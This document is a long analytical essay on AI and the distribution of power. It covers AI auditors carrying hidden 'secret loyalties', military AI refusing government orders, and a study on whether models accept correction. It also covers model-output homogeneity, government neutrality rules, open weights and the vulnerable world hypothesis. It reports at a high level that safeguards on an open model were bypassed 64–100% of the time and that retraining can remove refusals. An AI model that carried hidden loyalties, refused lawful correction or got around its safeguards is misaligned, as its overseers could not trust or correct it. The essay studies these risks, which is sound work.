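An AI used to audit other models could itself be compromised. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* asks whether hidden behaviour survives when developers turn a model into a safety classifier, a system that screens other models' inputs and outputs. If it does, an auditor who used a tool built from the suspect model might get a clean result because the tool has the same hidden behaviour. Tools from a different developer would be safer.

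Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid companies to keep any data, which makes it hard for them to check a model after deployment. It suggests that the government keep complete logs, and that software automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. AI agents could be easier to audit than human officials because their reasoning can be logged, but someone outside the executive would have to be able to read the logs.

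### AI that can refuse its government

An AI system that can refuse its government's orders has some power over that government, and might use it wrongly even without a secret loyalty. The 2025 workshop discussed an autonomous weapon that mistakenly refuses to attack a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who rely on it. A commander can replace one soldier who refuses, but if every soldier is a copy of the same model, a refusal blocks the order. Hegseth objected to a supplier's written limits on military AI, but the department could at least read and renegotiate those, while limits inside a model are harder to see.

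The danger is smaller if the system can only decline. It could record its reasons and hand the task to a person, without sabotaging the operation or trying to remove the official who gave the order. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from the *AI 2027* scenario that military AI could stay out of a truly ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This works only if the country keeps enough human soldiers, because if the army were made up of robots, their staying out could decide the crisis in favour of whoever else was armed.

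The system should also let people correct it. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested twelve models on whether users could exploit them and whether users could stop or correct them. Seven followed instructions in both kinds of test, which made them easy to control but also easy to misuse. Only two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, accepted correction without being exploitable. A model can therefore refuse misuse and still accept correction, at least in conversation, though both examples come from one developer.

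Anyone who can correct an AI system can also train it to stop refusing. A president who can order engineers to retrain the army's AI could have them remove its refusal to close parliament. Requiring more than one branch of government to approve retraining would prevent this, provided that the executive could not bypass the keys the other branches use to authorize it.

If a company writes the rule, voters have no direct way to change it, and the company gains power over the government even if the rule is a good one. A legislature could instead write and publish a short list of forbidden acts, leaving developers to decide how to train their models to comply. A would-be ruler with a majority could repeal the list, so it would be safer if changes took effect only after the next election.

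## Shared values across AI systems, and who chooses them

A short list of forbidden acts leaves developers free to decide almost everything else about how their models answer. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). If all the models they use lean the same way, the range of opinion could narrow even if no law forbids any view and no company tries to change anyone's mind.

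### Common agency and common motive

Buterin's distinction between common agency and common motive helps explain how this could happen. Actors have common agency if they act as one, like the departments of a single company. They have a common motive if they decide separately but act in the same way, like farmers who plant the same crop because it sells best.

Anti-monopoly law works well against common agency. If one company owned every chatbot, its chief executive could change what all of them told people about immigration, and splitting up the company would end that power. Some social media owners already have a smaller version of this power. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of Elon Musk's platform to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic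 feed made people's opinions more conservative.

Splitting up AI companies does much less to counter the motives they share. AI developers train on similar data, use similar methods and collect similar feedback. They also want to please the same large customers and avoid the same scandals. Ten such companies could still produce models with the same outlook. Nobody would dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, because nobody could change that outlook at will, but people would still have fewer views to choose from.

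### How alike the models are

The best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), who gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored the answers' similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the largest group of answers compared it to a river.

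Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared these scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests. Any two people writing about time would also use similar words. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore scored pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remained, but less than the original comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

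In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) added a human comparison by giving 23 open-weight models 390 prompts, in 13 languages, that volunteers had already answered. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for answers from two people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. They were also about four times as long, which could explain some of the similarity between models, since the researchers ruled out length as an explanation only for repetition within a single model.

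*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids most of these problems by asking for single words. Parikh asked 105 models to name something in each of 96 categories, usually eight times, and compared their answers in 20 of the categories with those American students gave around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students' first answers.

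| Category | Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of students' first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | Orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. Countries were the clearest exception, because most students named their own country.

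At these rates, three students who each name a tree have a 3% chance of all choosing oak (0.31³), while three models have about an 86% chance (0.95³). Someone who consults a second and third chatbot may therefore learn little that the first didn't tell them, and a government that uses several models to check one another may find that they make the same mistakes.

Preferring oaks isn't a political position, though, and models differ in how they handle politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who were identical except for their stated politics. GPT consistently accommodated the user's views, while Google's Gemma almost always declined to take a position. Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives, without agreeing with them. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

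Models that handle politics differently can still lean the same way. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that several model families were more receptive to arguments from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones. Changing the political material in the training data could substantially alter this difference.

### Where the sameness comes from

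Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on example conversations and adjust it further using feedback on its answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) investigated which stage makes answers alike. Answers were already very similar after fine-tuning on example conversations, before any feedback.

They then added one metaphor for each of five topics to the examples. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of new metaphors on the topic. When they used an odd image instead, such as time as a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. It began using the sandwich only after five to seven repetitions. Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn their preferences from the original text, and that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens them.

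When Parikh asked the models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Among the 122 words they gave, it ranked 113th in ordinary use, so the models aren't simply repeating the most common words.

Similar methods probably contribute too. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to shared architectures, the shared goal of predicting the next word, and overlapping fine-tuning procedures. Jiang and colleagues suspect that developers also share data sources or train on other models' output, but companies disclose too little for outsiders to check.

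Feedback could narrow answers further. Developers often use a reward model, a separate system that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of hundreds of answers and found that reward models predicted the average rating less well when people disagreed, or when they liked several answers about equally. A developer who trains a model to earn high scores may therefore push it towards one answer on the questions that divide people.

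Models' answers don't have to be this similar. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model share the same original training, yet Parikh found one far less conventional than the other. Users can also ask for variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write like a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. When Parikh asked models for an unusual fruit, 44% of their answers were durian.

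### Whether models change what people think

Similar models narrow opinion only if people adopt what they read. Chatbots can persuade people when set up to do so. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that chatbots shifted participants by about 10 points in other researchers' experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

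A chatbot can influence people who don't already agree with it. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* describes an experiment with liberal, conservative and unaltered versions of ChatGPT. Democrats and Republicans both leaned towards the views of whichever biased version they used. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) adds that the biased versions relied on framing, such as presenting a budget as a matter of security or fairness.

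AI writing suggestions can shift users' opinions even when users reject them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, some of them with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Those who used the tool moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. About three-quarters of the people with AI help thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer didn't prevent the shift.

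In all these experiments, researchers made the models biased on purpose. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested a model that nobody had told to take sides. Some of their 1,912 participants read GPT-4o's summaries of a 1919 strike and student protests in 1968, while others read Wikipedia's. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the opinions of GPT-4o's readers averaged 3.57 and those of Wikipedia's readers 3.47. The difference is small and comes from two events and one older model. But the summaries were accurate, so a fact-checker would not have caught the slant, and it could influence millions of readers in the same direction.

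AI can also make people's writing more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) studied people who wrote with AI suggestions. According to a summary of that study in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Indian participants who used the suggestions described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms.

Other findings count against a simple account of convergence. In Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx's *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six companies' models, most of them about policy proposals. The models changed opinions by similar amounts and in similar directions, with no significant overall difference between companies. This similarity could reflect a common motive, but participants' opinions spread out by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale instead of moving closer together. That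 increase wasn't significantly larger than in a control group that talked about travel.

The average shifts also tended to match those in deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issues. So similar influence isn't always a sign of indoctrination. Good textbooks from six publishers would probably move their readers in similar directions too.

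On one online platform, liberal and conservative commenters moved further apart after ChatGPT's release, but their discussions became more civil, according to *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026). People can also resist AI persuasion to some extent. Warning people that ChatGPT was politically biased made it 28% less persuasive in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

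Most of these experiments involved one or two conversations. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month study, points out that nobody has adequately tested everyday use over a politically meaningful period. There is therefore much stronger evidence that models resemble one another than that they are making people more alike.

### Government rules on model viewpoints

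Some governments have decided not to leave models' viewpoints to developers. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its stated aim is to keep federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders.

The order lets agencies buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking models give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for those judgements or can readily see them.

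Agencies enforce these principles through contracts. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. In December 2025 the White House's budget office published guidance telling agencies to obtain documents from suppliers, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance relies more on disclosure by suppliers than on tests that models must pass.

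China's rules go much further. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Their models must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The rules' stated aims include protecting national security and the public interest. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register the algorithms with the regulator.

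Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, a provider tests its model with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The provider also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A provider therefore can't comply simply by making its model avoid politics.

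China's requirement is a belief rule because it excludes models for the views they express. Its defenders could say that without such a rule, a country will import the values of foreign developers. That is a good reason to want domestic models, but not to make them all share one outlook.

The American order is harder to classify because it is partly a conduct rule and partly a belief rule. Its ban on hiding political judgements in a model governs conduct and applies to every party's judgements. But the only ideology it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, with unconscious bias and systemic racism among its examples, so a supplier might lose a contract because its model treats systemic racism as real.

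Its defenders can say that any customer may choose what to buy, that private customers remain free to use other models, and that suppliers can comply by disclosing their choices. But developers often sell much the same model to everyone, so terms written for government agencies could shape what the public gets. The wording also leaves officials a lot of discretion. After the government's treatment of Anthropic, which Trump called "woke", other companies may train their models to avoid annoying whoever is in office.

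Rules about which viewpoints AI models may express can put models that merely share a motive under one person's control. If every developer has to satisfy the same official, that official can change all their models at once, which no company could do. The European Union's AI Act carries less of this risk where it bans harmful manipulation, since that ban applies whatever view the manipulation promotes.

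### Whether anyone can test for neutrality

Officials could test a model by reversing the sides in a request. For example, they might ask for the best case for a higher minimum wage, then the best case against it, and compare the answers' quality. The test resembles a conduct rule because it would treat both camps alike, but it requires someone to decide which questions have two reasonable sides. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* treats abortion as contested and Nazism as morally settled. Few people would object to that, but many political arguments are about whether a question is settled. Officials had to make similar judgements about broadcasters under the Fairness Doctrine.

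A test could instead measure whether a model changes its users' opinions, but accurate information changes opinions too. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* used topics on which participants disagreed with most academic economists. If a chatbot persuaded people of the economists' view, an official who trusts economists would call that education, but others might call it bias.

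Hewitt and colleagues suggest comparing a model's influence with the results of deliberative polls. People would then need to agree only on what counts as a fair process, not on which opinions should win. The idea is promising, but someone still has to choose the experts and the reading material. Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to match the polls, since a model could produce the same shifts in opinion by worse means.

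Disclosure requires the fewest political judgements, because officials can demand a developer's instructions and test results without approving or rejecting the views in them. But the slant in GPT-4o's history summaries was probably not written down in any document. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any writing assistant has to choose framings, examples and arguments, even if its developer wants it to be neutral.

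A modest neutrality rule can avoid dictating what AI systems believe. It could ban hidden slanting, require developers to publish how their models respond when the sides in a request are swapped, and let customers judge the results. It would dictate beliefs if a regulator rejected models for straying too far from an official centre.

Requiring every model to pass a neutrality test would reduce pluralism, even if the test were perfect. A seminary, for example, wouldn't want its AI tutor to be neutral about God. The case for neutrality is much stronger for a government's own services, because people who deal with the tax office can't choose a different one.

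### Building models for people who disagree

Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to make AI serve people with different values. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways to do this: present the range of reasonable views, steer the model to particular values, or match a population's distribution of views. Developers can also ask the public to help write a model's rules.

Suppose 60% of people in a country think doctors should be free to help terminally ill patients end their lives, 30% disagree and 10% are unsure. A user asks a chatbot whether it is right for doctors to do this.

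If asked about assisted dying, a model that presents the range of reasonable views would explain the case for letting patients decide, the religious case against taking life, and the worry that disabled people might feel pressure to die. The user learns why others disagree. But the developer decides which views are reasonable, and users may never hear of one it leaves out. The order and length of the arguments can also favour one side. The method doesn't help much when an AI agent has to act, because a hospital's agent can't both arrange an assisted death and refuse to.

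With steering, a Catholic hospice could have a model that follows the Church's teaching, and a patients' group could have one that defends the right to die. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, argues that communities can now adjust models to their own norms at a fraction of the cost of training new ones. Perplexity, an American company, did something similar when it retrained DeepSeek's model, which reportedly followed Chinese censorship guidelines. Peter accepts that the original training data still shapes much of what a model writes. A community with unusual views may therefore need many examples to overcome what the model has already learned.

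Steering can also reinforce people's existing opinions. If a model infers that a user is Catholic and gives only the Church's view, the user may never hear a good argument for the other side. GPT already accommodated the politics of the scripted users, and real users can't see how a model treats other people. The proposal for a six-month study cites experiments in which people preferred chatbots that validated them, even when this made their attitudes more extreme, so a company that competes for users has a reason to flatter them.

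Users could choose the setting themselves and have an easy way to see the opposing case. A steered model could also still disagree with its user on some things. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with chatbots that presented themselves as supporters of one party. Polarisation fell when a chatbot from the participant's own side disagreed with them, mainly because participants felt less warmly towards their own side. Their views on the issue barely changed.

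A model that matches the population would support doctors' help to die in 60% of conversations, oppose it in 30% and be unsure in the rest. This suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, and *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) notes that suitably instructed models can reproduce the answers of human subgroups. Such a model suits a dying patient much less, because the answer would depend on chance. Views held by small minorities would also rarely appear. A user who asked ten times would have less than a 10% chance of getting a view that 1% of people hold. The developer would also have to choose which population to match, and a model that matched the whole world could misrepresent every country in it.

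Public input lets people influence the rules that shape all of a model's answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the statements with broad support across groups with different opinions. Only about half of the ideas in the resulting rules also appeared in Anthropic's own.

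Requiring broad support also excluded the most contested ideas. Participants disagreed about whether individual liberty should come before collective welfare, so no rule on that made the list. Similarly, a rule to explain both sides of assisted dying might pass, but a rule to treat life as sacred would probably fail. This protects people from having their opponents' values imposed on them, but it doesn't settle how the model should answer questions the rules leave open. A thousand Americans also can't speak for users in other countries, and giving everyone the same publicly approved model still means using one set of values for everyone.

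Whichever method developers use, they set the limits by deciding which views count as reasonable, how far a customer may steer the model, which population the model should match and whether to follow the public's advice. Some limits are necessary, since no community should be able to steer a model into helping it attack another. But a hospice that relies on a company's model can keep its Catholic settings only as long as the company allows them, unless the hospice can run its own model.

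## Spreading AI capability widely, and the danger of misuse

If the hospice ran its own model, no company could take away its Catholic settings. Many people who worry about concentrated power want to spread AI capability as widely as possible, to give hospices, schools and small countries this kind of independence. But whatever helps a hospice run its own model could also help someone attack the hospice's computers.

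### Using a model and controlling it

When customers use a model through its developer's service, the developer decides which requests it refuses and can change the model or close their accounts at any time. To control a model themselves, people need a copy of its weights and the hardware to run it. They can then retrain it, study it or keep the same version for years.

| Method | What outsiders get | What they still lack |
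|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A copy to run, study and retrain | The training data, and often the hardware |
| Duty to sell any model used internally | Use of the developer's best model | Control of the model |
| Interoperability | An easier way to switch services | Control of the model |
| Forced sharing of technology | Methods for building a similar model | The chips to apply them |
| Public AI | Models and computing power outside the big companies | Control, unless the public body grants it |

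Open weights give the most lasting independence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that users can keep their data private and that the provider can't alter or withdraw a model they have downloaded.

Cotra would require AI companies to sell access to any model they use internally. Rivals and governments could then use the same models as a company's own researchers, though the company would keep the weights. A company might try to evade the rule by charging an absurd price or selling a slower version. Cotra would have a third party verify compliance.

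To counter increasing returns, Buterin proposes mandatory diffusion, in which governments make leading companies share their technology or open it to competitors. His examples include the European Union's rule that devices must use a common charger and China's demands that foreign companies share technology with local partners. He also favours letting people build products that work with a company's service without its permission, such as an alternative app for a social network. For AI, a modest version might let users take their saved conversations to a rival chatbot, but sharing training methods would do much more to help rivals catch up.

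Governments and universities could also build their own AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues for a research commons with its own large computing clusters, funded by governments and philanthropists. One of his reasons is an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to secretly worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but researchers with their own capable model would not have had to depend on that decision. Konwinski accepts that a commons could not match the biggest companies' budgets.

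A state that owned the leading models might be no easier to hold to account than a company. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) therefore looks to data as another source of bargaining power. He imagines a public hospital system that puts its patients' records under a trustee, who uses them to train a medical model. Because nobody else has such detailed records, a model somewhat behind the frontier could still lead in medicine. Prewitt concedes that such trustees have few successful precedents.

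### What openness does when chips stay concentrated

Model weights are useless without the hardware to run them. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of 24 high-end gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, which a university can afford but most households can't.

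Hardware also determines how many copies of a model someone can run. If every developer published its weights and everyone used the best model, the five cloud companies that owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025 could still run about that share of the copies, giving them far more AI workers than anyone else. They could also train the next model sooner and decide not to publish it.

Openness can partly make up for a shortage of advanced chips. A US congressional advisory body, quoted in The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, found that China's open ecosystem lets it stay close to the frontier despite this disadvantage. However, publishing a model may also give the company or country behind it more power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* argues that cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and logistics networks,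 which produce data that improves the next models. It suggests that American companies may find this advantage hard to copy even if their models score higher on tests.

Control of chips still matters. According to the China Select Committee's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, the United States and its allies hold chokepoints that will determine how far China can go in AI.

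Open weights are good protection against a developer that wants to dictate how people use a model they already have, but they do much less to stop someone with most of the world's chips from gaining a decisive advantage. Preventing that also requires other actors to have computing power that the leader can't cut off.

### The House report on Chinese models

In an investigation published in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Airbnb, for example, runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant built on them handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)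 adds that neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

The committees' chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Another House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small telephone companies kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be even harder to remove, because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

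The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep working even if Alibaba stopped supporting it. But Airbnb might come to depend on new versions, and the report describes signs that these may not stay freely available. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best models.

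Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss it, and Lamerton and Roger's experiments with secret loyalties support that warning. Inspecting the training data worked best in those experiments, but the developer of an open-weight model may keep that data private, even though anyone can inspect the model's internal workings.

The report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and developing American open-weight models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A Brookings researcher quoted on Slashdot thinks the government could restrict what its agencies and contractors use, but that banning the models altogether is impossible.

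A restriction based on a model's country of origin would apply to a Chinese model whatever opinions it expressed, so it is not quite a rule about beliefs. But the chairmen also argue that a model brings its developers' priorities and assumptions into every company that uses it, and that reasoning could justify excluding almost any foreign model. The proposal for American open-weight models is better for pluralism because it would give people more choices, as long as the government didn't require the new models to share its outlook.

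### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching argument against spreading capability in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

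Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Governments might try to confiscate glass and search homes, but they would probably still lose many cities.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

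1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries think their vital security is at stake.
3. People and states have a wide variety of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

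Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

The world could be vulnerable in several ways, such as through weapons that reward whichever country strikes first. The most relevant to spreading AI is that individuals or small groups could easily cause mass destruction. How easy this has to be to threaten civilisation depends on how much damage each attack can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years.

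Bostrom lists four possible ways to avoid such a catastrophe: restricting technology, making people's motives less varied, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two. To deal with every possible technology that would make mass destruction easy, he thinks the world would need real-time surveillance everywhere, perhaps before anyone invented the technology.

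The danger of misuse is the hardest argument for curbing pluralism to answer, because people's different motives are part of what makes the world vulnerable. Dividing power among more companies and countries usually makes it harder for anyone to become a tyrant, but here it could give more people the chance to kill millions. A single project that controlled all dangerous AI would reduce that danger, as would a global surveillance system, but both would do so by concentrating power. Whoever ran the surveillance system would know about every monastery, commune and opposition party.

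### Which premises carry the argument

Suppose a million people could use some technology to devastate civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The table shows how different measures would change that probability.

| Measure | Chance of devastation in a year |
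|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Persuasion halves each person's chance of trying | 39% |
| Police stop 90% of attempts | 10% |
| Police stop 99% of attempts | 1% |
| Only 10,000 people have access | 1% |
| Defences make 99% of attempts fail | 1% |

The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why uniform beliefs would be a poor remedy. Even if a government's propaganda halved the number of people willing to destroy the world, devastation would be 99% likely within ten years. The government would have to persuade nearly all of them without knowing who they were. Limiting access or improving defences could reduce the risk as much as near-perfect policing, whatever people believed.

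The existence of a few murderous people would justify total surveillance only if defences failed and every practical way of limiting access failed too. Bostrom himself gives an example of how to limit access. Instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, a government could have a few closely monitored companies make it to order, which wouldn't require watching people who never ordered any.

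Surveillance must also be less dangerous than what it prevents. If a would-be tyrant had a 1% chance of capturing the system each year, one would probably capture it within a century. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier, and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance. Still, someone who was certain that a black ball was coming and that only surveillance could stop it might reasonably accept the surveillance. The disagreement is mostly about whether other measures would work.

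### Building defences first

Buterin's answer is d/acc, which stands for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, and prefers ones that don't require a central authority. For instance, better air filters would slow the spread of an engineered virus as well as ordinary flu. They would protect a seminary and an atheist society equally, without anyone having to monitor what happens in either.

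Software provides the best evidence so far on whether defence can keep up with attack, because AI now finds software flaws on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. It gave selected defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about five months later the open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind.

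Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. To fix 10,000 flaws in five months, programmers would have had to fix about 66 a day. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it warned that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years. A fix can also help attackers for a while because it reveals where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

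Open models also help defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's developer, Z.ai, used it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Open models are cheap, too. When AISI had models attack a simulated company network, one long attempt cost about $85 with a leading closed model and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. At that price, both a small hospital and a criminal could afford to probe the hospital's network for weaknesses.

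The criminal also faces fewer obstacles than with a closed model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China Select Committee say this costs a few thousand dollars.

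Some results have been more reassuring. In July, American and British government testers found that the open-weight Kimi K3 could not run code of its choosing on a target in any of 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. But in August Z.ai reported that another open model, GLM-5.3, scored 54% on that test overall, compared with the 32% CAISI reported for Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the testing company had recorded for an open model.

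In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacks were serious but fell far short of devastation as Bostrom defines it. The evidence so far suggests that AI helps defenders find flaws faster than people can fix them, and that open models soon give attackers similar abilities. It doesn't show that defence is hopeless. Biological attacks could be harder to defend against, because human immune systems can't be updated overnight as software can.

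### Giving defenders a head start

Developers stage releases to compensate for slow repairs. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for months, while Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws but not to replace a hospital's old equipment. Any head start also ends once a less careful developer publishes a similar model.

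Letting the developer choose which defenders get access also gives it power over who is safe. It could favour its customers or leave out a foreign government it dislikes. Published criteria and an outside body to hear appeals would make the choice less arbitrary. A bank that can show it protects its systems should qualify regardless of what its directors think of the developer.

Staged release conflicts with Cotra's rule that a company must sell any model it uses internally to anyone. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to offer Mythos Preview to criminals or stop using it. A workable compromise would let companies refuse customers who fail security checks, but require them to serve everyone who passes. Rivals and public auditors would need to be able to pass, or the developer would still have exclusive access.

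Any rule that keeps competitors close in capability also intensifies the race between them, so it may reduce the danger from the leader's owners but increase the danger from its AI.

### Matching access to the danger

Most uses of AI don't need restrictions like those on Mythos Preview. Anyone could use a model that teaches history, while users might have to register for a model that builds attacks on software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already require registration for their most capable hacking models. Help with designing pathogens could be available only in supervised laboratories.

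Limits on access to AI are compatible with pluralism if they depend on what people want to do and how safely they can do it. Under that standard, a licensing office could refuse someone convicted of hacking, but it could not refuse a mosque's technicians because of their religion. Officials may be tempted to treat unpopular beliefs as a sign of danger, so applicants need to be told why they were refused and be able to appeal to a court that can overturn the decision.

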